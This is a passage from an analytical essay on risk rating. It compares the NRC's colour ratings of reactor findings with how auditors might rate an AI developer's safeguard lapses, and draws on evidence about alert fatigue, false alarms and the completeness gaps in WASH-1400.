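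The NRC has replaced the 2021 edition twice. The December 2024 revision added a guide to choosing the best available information, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 24-044* (2024). The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) lists another edition, dated 30 April 2026, which accompanied the NRC's move of the test for minor deficiencies to a different part of the manual. The NRC states that this move did not affect how it evaluates findings that may be above Green, so the realism rule probably still applies, although its wording may have changed.

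### Faults that overlap

The NRC rates the realistic severity of each lapse separately, even when several things were wrong at the plant at once. If two unrelated lapses disable two pumps at the same time, analysts rate each lapse as though the other pump were working normally. If other equipment was out for planned maintenance, they use its average availability.

Suppose the imaginary plant has a CDF of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year with either of two pumps out of service, and 10⁻³ with both out. The baseline is 2 × 10⁻⁵, as before. Both pumps fail for the same 36.5 days, a tenth of a year. Rated separately, each failure adds 6 × 10⁻⁶ and is White. Together they add 0.1 × 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ = 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost Red.

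The NRC does this because a rating measures an operator's performance, and an unrelated fault at the same time should not make the rating worse. The Action Matrix is supposed to add up the findings afterwards, and managers may depart from it if the resulting response seems wrong. If a single lapse disabled both pumps, analysts would rate the combined effect.

AI auditors would need a similar convention. For example, the developer's classifier might have been off while the team that reviews suspicious accounts was short-staffed. Together, the two problems could be much more dangerous than either alone, and auditors who rated them separately would need another way to account for the combined danger.

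### Best available information

The NRC defines the best available information as information that is accessible, applicable and ready for use when staff review a finding. It should also be the information that best reflects the finding's circumstances. An estimate can meet this definition and still be poor if nobody has anything better.

The 255-day goal covers several steps. If a finding does not screen as Green, a review board normally agrees on what the operator did wrong and how to analyse it. A panel of managers then decides on a preliminary rating. At this point, the NRC wants staff to explain what further information might change the result. The operator can respond in writing or at a public conference, and the panel then makes the final decision. If the operator cannot supply enough information within a reasonable time, the panel decides using the information it has.

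Panel members consider evidence that would raise the risk estimate as well as evidence that would lower it. The NRC does not expect them all to view uncertainty the same way, but they must reach a consensus.

The operator usually knows its plant better than the panel does, and it benefits from a lower rating. Staff must consider what the operator sends them, but they do not negotiate, and inspectors should not ask the operator for a specific analysis. If operators mostly volunteer evidence that helps their case, the best available information could still favour a low rating. Outsiders have limited means of checking, because the NRC has restricted access to its models of individual plants since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC acknowledges that this leaves the public less able to take part in discussing them.

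The guide added in 2024 grew out of a review of how long ratings took. In *Best Available Information Decision Guide*, a presentation at an NRC public meeting, Garmoe (2024) called the earlier guidance "limited and limiting". The new guide offers considerations, not requirements, for judging whether new information improves on what staff already know. Garmoe gave several reasons to rate findings quickly, including that inspectors have to check the operator's corrective work and that the assessment of a plant should reflect its current performance. A rough rating may therefore be more useful than a precise one that takes another year.

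### How much error a colour band absorbs

The NRC's colour bands are wide, so an estimate can be somewhat wrong and still give the right colour, but the more uncertain the estimate is, the more likely it is to give the wrong one. For example, an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ is in the middle of the White band on a multiplicative scale, so the true value could be about three times higher or lower and still be White.

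Suppose the true risk follows a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve from the earlier dose example, with its median in the middle of White. The true risk has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the distribution's 95th percentile. If the 95th percentile is 3.2 times the median, White has a 90 per cent chance of being the correct colour. If it is ten times the median, the chance falls to 59 per cent. At 100 times, it is 32 per cent, so an analyst who chooses White is more likely to be wrong than right.

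### A one-in-ten chance of a tenfold risk

An analyst with good information can still be unsure what to call the best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser gave a simple case. There is a 90 per cent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is:

0.9 × 1 in 100,000 + 0.1 × 10 in 100,000 = 1.9 in 100,000

The mean is almost twice the median, and the upper value is more than five times the mean. If these numbers were yearly increases in CDF, the median would be at the very top of White and the mean would be Yellow.

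The mean is the better choice for anyone who cares about total harm. If 100 unrelated chemicals each carried this uncertain risk and each threatened a million people, about 90 would cause ten cases of illness each and about ten would cause 100 each, for a total of about 1,900. Adding up the means gives this total, while adding up the medians gives 1,000 and adding up the upper values gives 10,000.

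For a single chemical, though, the mean is always wrong, because the true risk is either 1 or 10 in 100,000. The median is exactly right nine times in ten. An auditor who wants to assign the correct colour as often as possible would choose the median here, and one who wants to direct effort where it prevents the most harm would choose the mean.

The NRC favours the mean when it weighs costs against benefits. One commenter on the 1995 policy asked it to make mean risk the only basis for deciding whether a plant improvement was worth its cost at $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of radiation dose summed over a population). The NRC replied that its policy on safety goals already covered the use of means in such analyses. The realism rule for findings concerns the assumptions that go into an estimate and does not specify which statistic to use, so an analyst who makes every assumption realistic must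 still choose which summary of the result to report.

### Why the mean grows faster than the median

The choice matters more when a risk could span several orders of magnitude. For a log-normal risk, two formulas describe the difference:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

95th percentile = median × exp(1.645σ)

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk, so a larger σ means more uncertainty. The 1.645 is there because 5 per cent of the area under a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre.

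The mean exceeds the median because high errors count for more than low ones. A risk that turns out to be ten times the median adds nine times the median to the harm, while one that turns out to be a tenth of the median removes only nine tenths of the median.

The exponent in the first formula grows in proportion to σ², and the exponent in the second grows in proportion to σ, so the mean eventually overtakes the 95th percentile as uncertainty increases. The two are equal when σ²/2 = 1.645σ, which gives σ = 3.29, and both are then about 224 times the median. Above that value of σ, an analyst who reports the mean as a best estimate gives a higher figure than one who reports the 95th percentile to be cautious.

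Realistic inputs may also combine into an unrealistic result. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same data, so that any error in one estimate is repeated in the other. Squaring the mean failure probability then understates the mean probability that both pumps fail independently, because the mean of the square is larger than the square of the mean. For a log-normal quantity, it is larger by a factor of exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the squared mean is about seven times too low. The NRC calls this shared uncertainty the state-of-knowledge correlation in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in risk models, and expects analysts to check whether it matters.

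### Rating the classifier outage

The fictional auditors can try the same calculation on the classifier that was off for nine days. They choose an attack that hurts people as the bad outcome and borrow the NRC's bands as the scale, replacing ΔCDF with the probability that the outage led to such an attack. The NRC accepts the probability added during the exposure time as numerically equivalent to ΔCDF. There is no reason to think the NRC's thresholds are right for AI, because an attack could do more or less harm than a damaged reactor core.

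The auditors estimate a probability for each step, given that the earlier steps took place. These figures are invented:

| Step | Median probability |
|---|---|
| A capable person sought dangerous help during the nine days | 3% |
| That person reached the unprotected traffic | 2% |
| The answer was worth more than what the person could find elsewhere | 2.5% |
| The person used it in an attack that hurt people | 2% |

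Multiplied together, they give 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one chance in three million. If the errors at the four steps are independent and log-normal, this product is also the median of the combined probability. It is Green however uncertain the auditors are. The other two statistics depend on the uncertainty:

| 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (White) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ (Green) |
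| 30 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ (White) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ (White) |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (Yellow) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (Yellow) |
| 300 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ (Yellow) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (Red) |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ (Red) | 2 × 10⁻³ (Red) |

The auditors' 95th percentile could easily be 100 times their median. When errors are independent, their values of σ² add up, so four equally uncertain steps have twice the σ of one step. If the 95th percentile at each step is about three times the median, the combined multiple is about ten. If it is ten times the median at each step, which is not extreme when there is no record of similar outages, the combined multiple is 100. The errors may not be independent, though. If the auditors misjudge attackers in the same direction at every step, the multiple could approach 10,000.

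With a multiple of 100, the auditors believe there is a two-in-three chance that the true risk is Green, and only about a one-in-ten chance that it is Yellow or Red. The median is therefore Green, but the mean is Yellow. Two auditors can agree on every probability in the analysis and still give ratings two colours apart if one reports the median and the other reports the mean.

### A mean that depends on the tail

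The Yellow rating comes mostly from values that the auditors consider unlikely. With a multiple of 100, risks above the 95th percentile supply 88 per cent of the mean, and those above the 99th percentile, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, supply 68 per cent. No one has measured how often a classifier outage is that dangerous. The auditors got those values by choosing a log-normal curve and extending it far beyond their evidence.

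A small change to the upper tail of the distribution can change the colour. Suppose a second auditor accepts the same distribution but thinks the risk cannot exceed 3 × 10⁻⁴, and counts every higher value as 3 × 10⁻⁴. The two auditors agree on the median, the 95th percentile and the 99th percentile, and disagree only about the top 0.7 per cent of cases. Yet the second auditor's mean is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is White. The records of one outage could hardly show which auditor is right.

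The log-normal curve also gives some weight to probabilities above 1, which are impossible. When the multiple is 100, capping the combined probability at 1 makes almost no difference to the mean. Capping each of the four steps lowers the mean from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is still Yellow. When the multiple is 1,000, nearly three quarters of the mean comes from impossible values. Capping the combined probability lowers the mean from 2 × 10⁻³ to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is still well inside Red. Even with a cap, the mean depends on a tail that nobody has checked.

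The mean therefore has the same weakness as worst-case rating. It can make a finding look more severe simply because less is known about it. If better logs reduced the multiple from 100 to 10 without changing the median, the mean would fall from Yellow to Green. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, but it also means a high rating may reflect the auditors' ignorance more than the danger.

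The median has the opposite weakness, because it stays at 3 × 10⁻⁷ whether the auditors know the risk to within a factor of three or hardly at all. A reader who sees only a Green rating therefore cannot tell a well-understood minor lapse from one that might have been disastrous.

Whether the mean or the median is the better estimate depends on the finding. The case for the mean is stronger when evidence supports the upper tail, because rare severe outcomes are part of the risk. When the tail comes only from the choice of curve, the mean may be falsely precise. Auditors can then report the median and the 95th percentile together, give the mean with the assumption that produced it, and state whether the colour rating depends on which statistic they use.

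## What happens when too many findings are rated serious

A regulator may accept many false alarms to avoid ever missing a serious hazard. How much harm those false alarms do depends on how rare serious hazards are, and on whether people keep responding to high ratings as they become more common.

### The arithmetic of rare hazards

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 findings, ten are serious. An auditor who uses conservative bounding flags all ten, along with 300 that are not serious, while one who uses best-estimate rating flags seven of the ten, along with 30 that are not. This pattern is typical of any search for something rare.

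| | Conservative bounding | Best-estimate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Serious findings flagged | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Other findings flagged | 300 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Total flags | 310 | 37 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3% | 19% |

Even the best-estimate auditor is wrong about four flags in five. There are 99 ordinary findings for every serious one, so a modest error rate among the ordinary ones produces more false flags than correct ones. If 100 of the 1,000 findings were serious and both auditors kept the same error rates, 27 per cent of the bounding flags and 72 per cent of the best-estimate flags would be correct. A method that works well where serious faults are common can therefore produce mostly false flags where they are rare.

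If staff act on every flag, bounding is safer, because they deal with ten serious findings instead of seven. If they act on a fraction *a* of the bounding flags and a fraction *b* of the best-estimate flags, they deal with an average of 10*a* serious findings under bounding and 7*b* under best-estimate rating. Bounding is therefore safer only if *a* is greater than 0.7*b*, meaning that staff act on its flags more than 70 per cent as often as they would on best-estimate flags.

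Even careful staff can fall below that level. If they have time for only 37 investigations, they can check every best-estimate flag and deal with seven serious findings. If they instead pick 37 of the 310 bounding flags at random, they will deal with about one. They would need 217 investigations to reach seven.

The 70 per cent figure assumes that staff ignore serious and trivial flags equally often. If they can partly tell the two apart, they can ignore many more flags and still do better with bounding. For example, staff who ignore half of the trivial flags but only one of the ten serious ones act on 51 per cent of all flags, yet they deal with nine serious findings. Whether fatigue cancels the benefit of caution therefore depends on how often people ignore the warnings that matter, but most research measures how often they ignore warnings of any kind.

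### Hospital alerts

Hospitals have unusually good records of how people respond to frequent warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may display an alert, for instance because the drug interacts with another the patient takes. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. Clinical reviewers judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. A doctor may know, for example, that the patient has already taken the combination of drugs safely, or may plan to monitor its effects. But inappropriate overrides increased adverse drug events in all five of the studies that examined them.

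Many of these systems are about as imprecise as the two imaginary auditors. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, researchers judged that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Some of the other alerts were about problems doctors were already dealing with, and the rest did not matter for the patient.

People may still override warnings that are labelled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88 per cent of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3 per cent of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner triggered half of all the alerts.

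However, prescribers accepted 79 per cent of the pharmacists' recommendations, compared with 12 per cent of the original alerts. The pharmacists had removed most of the false alarms, and the prescribers seem to have noticed, which suggests that they had not stopped listening to warnings altogether.

### Does volume reduce attention?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings when most of them prove unimportant. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too little time to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they might gradually get used to an alert and stop noticing it.

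The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts.

The results fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference, so a busy schedule alone did not explain the decline.

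In the example of the 1,000 findings, a 30 per cent drop would exactly cancel the advantage of bounding. A drop that large can also mean that adding warnings reduces the total number accepted. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the association is causal, adding one more would raise the number of reminders by 31 per cent but lower the number accepted by about 8 per cent.

The association may not be fully causal, because the researchers compared clinicians with one another and did not change anyone's alerts. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, but other differences could remain. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with a simple theory of overload. The acceptance rate for drug alerts themselves was below 1 per cent, so it had little room to fall further.

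The researchers followed six new reminders and found no sign that clinicians got used to particular alerts, as acceptance did not decline after an early peak. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes two medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013. Acceptance therefore fell by about a quarter, though the alerts and patients may also have changed over those nine years.

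According to Ancker and colleagues, it is well established in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, that false alarms make people respond less because they learn, consciously or not, that the alarm is unreliable. This would greatly weaken a method with few correct flags. If staff acted on each auditor's flags exactly as often as those flags had proved right, they would deal with an average of 0.3 serious findings under bounding and 1.3 under best-estimate rating. Neither auditor would be much use, though staff would deal with about four times as many serious findings under best-estimate rating.

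That is an extreme assumption, and hospital studies do not consistently show even a mild version of it. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden. The evidence of harm is more consistent for patient monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies of alerting: 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. These counts do not show how large the effects were. In some hospitals, earlier experience had exhausted the nurses, so staff deliberately avoided alarms or disabled them, and a disabled alarm has no benefit.

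### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If people ignore important alerts because there are too many, removing the less important ones should help. In January 2014 a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those for severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

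The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 per cent. Among orders that triggered only one alert, acceptance rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent for interaction alerts, stayed at 7.7 per cent for duplicate-drug alerts, and fell from 21.4 to 17.9 per cent for allergy alerts. The hospital had hoped that staff with fewer interruptions would pay more attention to every type of remaining alert, but they did not.

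Even the rise in the acceptance rate for interaction alerts is hard to interpret, because the hospital's earlier records did not distinguish severe alerts from intermediate ones. Doctors may always have accepted about 4 per cent of severe alerts, with a lower rate for intermediate ones bringing down the average. If so, the change did not make doctors more attentive. The number of accepted interaction alerts in this group also fell from 398 to 175, so the hospital lost some warnings that doctors would have acted on. The researchers did not measure whether patients came to more or less harm.

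In a separate study, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. In its survey, 76 per cent of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81 per cent said alerts overwhelmed them and 55 per cent admitted dismissing them unread. Doctors may need time to relearn that alerts deserve attention, or they may have been dismissing the remaining alerts for other reasons. An organisation that has rated too many findings serious therefore cannot count on regaining people's attention just by rating fewer that way.

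### Keeping the top rating rare

Another possible remedy is to keep the alerts but make the severe ones stand out. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared hospitals that showed different levels of severity with hospitals that did not. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts where the software separated alerts by level, but only 34 per cent where it did not.

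The comparison involved only two hospitals, which could have differed in other ways. Full compliance is also suspicious, because software can enforce it by refusing to process an order. Still, the result suggests one way over-rating does damage. A scale guides attention only if the top level means something different from the levels below it. If auditors put most uncertain findings in the top level, they lose that distinction, even if each rating is defensible as a precaution.

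Software security teams face a related problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10 for how bad it would be if somebody exploited it, but the score does not estimate how likely that is. A team that repairs flaws strictly in order of base score may therefore spend its time on severe flaws that attackers ignore, leaving open a lower-scored flaw that they are exploiting. Auditors of an AI developer could make the same mistake if they rated a broken safeguard only by the worst thing it might permit.

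### Tornado warnings

The public receives far fewer warnings than a doctor does, and the stakes are often higher. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, where no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. That false alarm rate is slightly lower than the best-estimate auditor's and much lower than the bounding auditor's.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter examined whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, varies across the United States, so they estimated how casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 depended on the local ratio, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by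 14 to 32 per cent. The results held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

Simmons and Sutter also estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by between 4 and 11 per cent. But forecasters who issue fewer warnings to avoid false alarms will also miss more tornadoes or warn people later. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. Their work therefore supports the view that false alarms cause harm, but not a general rule that forecasters should warn less.

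The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. As a result, they give fewer false alarms but miss more storms. Simmons saw merit in the change despite the risk.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues studied what people did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures do not show. Between 2008 and 2010 they interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 weather events in different counties. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18 per cent lower odds of doing anything in response.

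Yet these people did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from one to ten, 65 per cent answered one or two. Their answers were not related to the actual ratio in their county once the researchers controlled for other factors, and did not predict who took action. If people had learned to distrust warnings because of false alarms, one might expect them to have noticed the false alarms. People can learn from experience without being able to describe it, but another difference between the counties could also explain the result. Only 11 per cent of the sample responded. Everyone in a county also had the same false-alarm ratio, so the researchers were comparing only 17 ratios, and the evidence is weaker than 804 interviews would suggest.

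A larger project, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect when it combined four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to act. The researchers concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". Trainor and colleagues also list several older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes in which false alarms had little or no effect on how people responded.

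### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, by Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, examined more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. It used location data from 17 million mobile devices to compare people's movement in the minutes just before and after each alert. Movement rose sharply when an alert came, but by the summer it rose much less than it had in the spring.

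The decline did not appear to be a harmless result of people finding better ways to shelter. Device altitudes showed no sign that more people were going underground, and the decline also appeared among devices that stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout an alert, whose owners could not have been sheltering at home. People also responded less even where alerts had been more informative, so false alarms could not fully explain the change. The response was weakest in places that had recently spent a long time under alert.

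The researchers estimated that the public response to alerts prevented 35 to 45 per cent of potential civilian casualties. If people had kept responding as they did at first, 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties in the later months might have been avoided. These estimates depend on how much moving protects people, which is harder to establish than whether they move. But the decline in movement is strong evidence that people can tire of warnings even when the danger is real.

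That decline was not inevitable. People's response to alerts was nearly twice as large on days when the government sent an additional nationwide message about Russian operations, and also among people about 275 kilometres closer to the front. In both cases, people had a more concrete reason to think that the alert concerned them.

### When fatigue is likely

Alert frequency probably explains much of the difference between these cases. A clinician may see several alerts in a single visit, and Ukrainians lived under long and repeated alarms. Most people get tornado warnings rarely enough that they may still notice each one, which would explain why the evidence of fatigue is weaker for those warnings.

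People also respond differently when they can check a warning themselves. Someone who hears a tornado siren can look outside or turn on the television. A doctor can consult the patient's history, and often has good reason to override an alert. Someone who hears an air-raid alert has little other information. The research methods differ too. Studies of casualties and phone movements measure outcomes or behavior, whereas most of the studies that found no effect relied on self-reports.

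Reactor findings differ from all of these warnings because the Action Matrix assigns a response to a high rating, so NRC staff cannot simply dismiss it. If the NRC over-rated many findings, its inspectors would be more likely to run short of time than to stop believing the ratings. As Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out about environmental regulation, exaggerated risks misorder an agency's priorities and also divert its attention from better uses.

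The same would hold for an outside auditor who gave an AI developer a handful of findings a year, each with a required response. The hospital evidence may be a better guide to what happens within the developer. Engineers who receive dozens of automated safety flags a day, with no duty to investigate each one, are in much the same position as the clinicians in New York. The developer of the fictional classifier could record how often its own staff dismiss flags and have someone else check a sample of those dismissals.

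### The regulator's credibility

A regulator that over-rates findings might also lose the trust of the people it oversees. Nuclear operators have long accused the NRC of excessive caution. Before 2000, the agency graded plants in periodic assessments and kept a watch list of those that worried it most. Operators complained that the grades depended too much on the opinions of NRC staff. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee handled the NRC's budget, threatened to cut that budget sharply. The colour ratings, with their numerical thresholds, were part of the reform that followed.

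A year earlier, in 1997, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office had made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was not doing enough to make operators fix long-standing safety problems. Both criticisms could have been correct, because a regulator that relies on loosely defined judgement can be too strict about one plant and too lenient about another.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC. In it he blamed the agency for guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the cost, and called for changes to reactor oversight that would reduce unnecessary burdens. Much of the order was about licensing new reactors. It is evidence of political pressure on the NRC, but not of how often inspectors rate findings too severely.

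The NRC attributes its 2026 revision of the test for minor deficiencies to Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law intended to speed up the development of nuclear power. The NRC moved the test into its manual on significance ratings, which has a more structured method, to make decisions less subjective and more consistent. The revision did not change how findings above Green are treated, so it could not correct any tendency to rate findings White or Yellow too often.

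The same manual also limits the effort spent on small matters. Inspectors may drop an issue when the requirement behind it is ambiguous, resolving the ambiguity would take a lot of work, and the issue would be of very low significance even if it proved valid. They must not drop it if it needs a detailed risk evaluation. Dropping minor issues saves time that inspectors might otherwise spend arguing over the wording of a licence.

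The manual also requires staff who disagree with the result of the screening test to take the matter to a review board and then get a division director's approval. In both of the manual's examples, the staff member thinks the result is too low. The procedure therefore makes it harder to raise a rating on instinct, which should limit over-rating. It may also discourage an inspector whose instinct is right, since accepting the lower result takes no extra work.

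None of this shows that over-rating has made people trust the NRC less. Operators save money when oversight is lighter, so they would probably complain even if every rating were correct. Politicians who want more reactors have a similar reason to call the agency too cautious. Such complaints can still harm a regulator by threatening its budget or legal powers, but that is different from a loss of trust. To document a loss of trust, researchers would have to ask operators, workers or the public whether they believe the ratings, and compare the answers before and after a run of false alarms.

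Researchers have come closer to doing this for weather forecasts. Trainor and colleagues describe an earlier study by Ripberger and colleagues that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to people's trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to future warnings. The responses were hypothetical, so the study shows only what people expected to do. But it suggests that a warning service can lose trust by warning too little as well as too much.

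People interviewed by Trainor and colleagues also seemed to care about why a false alarm happened. About 41 per cent of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable prediction that did not come true. Another 35 per cent described it as a warning given without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. People who trusted their local forecasters more also thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may have made them more forgiving, or fewer memorable false alarms may have made them more trusting.

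If the same is true of inspections, an operator or AI developer may forgive a high rating that later proves wrong, as long as the auditor can show what evidence supported it at the time. A rating based on a string of worst-case assumptions is harder to defend, because the developer can point to each assumption that proved false. Auditors need the same kind of evidence to support a lenient rating. When workers found a deeply corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, critics asked why the NRC had let the plant keep running, and the NRC could not have answered them by pointing to a record of avoiding false alarms.

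## How realistic estimates miss serious hazards

The NRC had a numerical estimate of the risk when it let Davis-Besse keep running, but the estimate was too low. Analysts can underestimate risk even when they make every assumption in good faith. They may leave out an accident path, trust too narrow a range, or face pressure to treat missing evidence as reassuring. Omissions and narrow ranges had already damaged the reputation of the first large study of reactor risk a quarter-century earlier.

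### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, to fill the gap left by WASH-740. Its analysts examined two reactors in detail, tracing mishaps forward, as later PRAs do, and tracing failures back to their possible causes.

When the NRC published the final version in October 1975, it announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It estimated that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident. After a congressman expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, including earlier critics and defenders of the study.

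Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They considered the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

### Accident paths left out

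A reactor accident can unfold in billions of ways, so the study's analysts had to select a few that seemed to matter. An error in a pump's failure rate can raise or lower a risk estimate, but leaving out an accident path can only lower it, because every path adds some probability. Because of this completeness uncertainty, a best estimate can be too low even when every number in the model is realistic.

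The study's analysts deliberately omitted fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people because they had concluded that these added almost nothing to the risk. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, were not convinced. In March 1975, months before the final version appeared, a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled safety equipment, which was evidence that the study understated the risk from fires. But the operators had found other ways to cool the reactor, and the reviewers thought that the study exaggerated risk by making no allowance for such improvisation.

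Other omissions are unknown. The reviewers asked whether the study could have missed a path that would at least double the total risk, but none had come to light in three years. Some concluded that undiscovered paths would multiply the estimate by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever be confident that the risk of a meltdown was far below the limit set by experience.

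That limit was not very reassuring. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true rate were one meltdown per 100 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would still be about one in twenty.

An organisation can also neglect a hazard that its analysts have found. The study had identified small leaks, minor disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. In March 1979, six months after their report, all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), by auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), noted that the NRC had made little use of such assessments before the accident. It also described a defect that one assessment had uncovered at a plant, where the failure of either of two relays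 would have disabled an emergency power system. The plant's owner quickly fixed the defect.

In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) tell analysts to check whether each item missing from a model could matter to the decision. Their guidance on completeness also includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Analysts can check only gaps that someone has noticed, but monitoring may reveal others.

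The auditors of the misuse classifier have the same problem. Their estimate covers four steps by which one person goes from a request to an attack. If that person could instead publish the answer for others to use, the estimate omits that route, and making the four probabilities more realistic would not add it.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The study's analysts gave their estimate of meltdown risk an uncertainty of a factor of five. Lewis and colleagues thought this was too small, though they did not have time to calculate a better figure. The analysts had in places derived an entire probability distribution from a few data points. They had also extended their results from two reactors to about 100 without adding uncertainty for the differences. Many of the other reactors lacked an automatic pump shut-off that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely at one of the two reactors studied.

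The reviewers' most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The analysts wanted the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. From this they calculated two bounds:

- If the rods fail independently, the probability is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².
- If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables all three, the probability is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

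They then multiplied the bounds and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers called the lower bound absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". With so little data, they would have preferred defensible bounds to a single number.

The consequences for the study as a whole are less clear. NRC staff later estimated how often a reactor's entire shutdown system would fail on demand, using one real failure in 659 reactor-years. Their figure was only four to five times higher than the study's.

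Narrow uncertainty ranges matter for severity ratings because they make a serious outcome look almost impossible. Suppose analysts estimate a finding's median ΔCDF at 10⁻⁷ a year, which is Green, with log-normal uncertainty. If the 95th percentile is five times the median, the chance that the finding is really Yellow or Red is about one in 800,000. If the 95th percentile is 50 times the median, the chance is about one in 38. A regulator could safely disregard the finding only in the first case, even though the median is the same in both.

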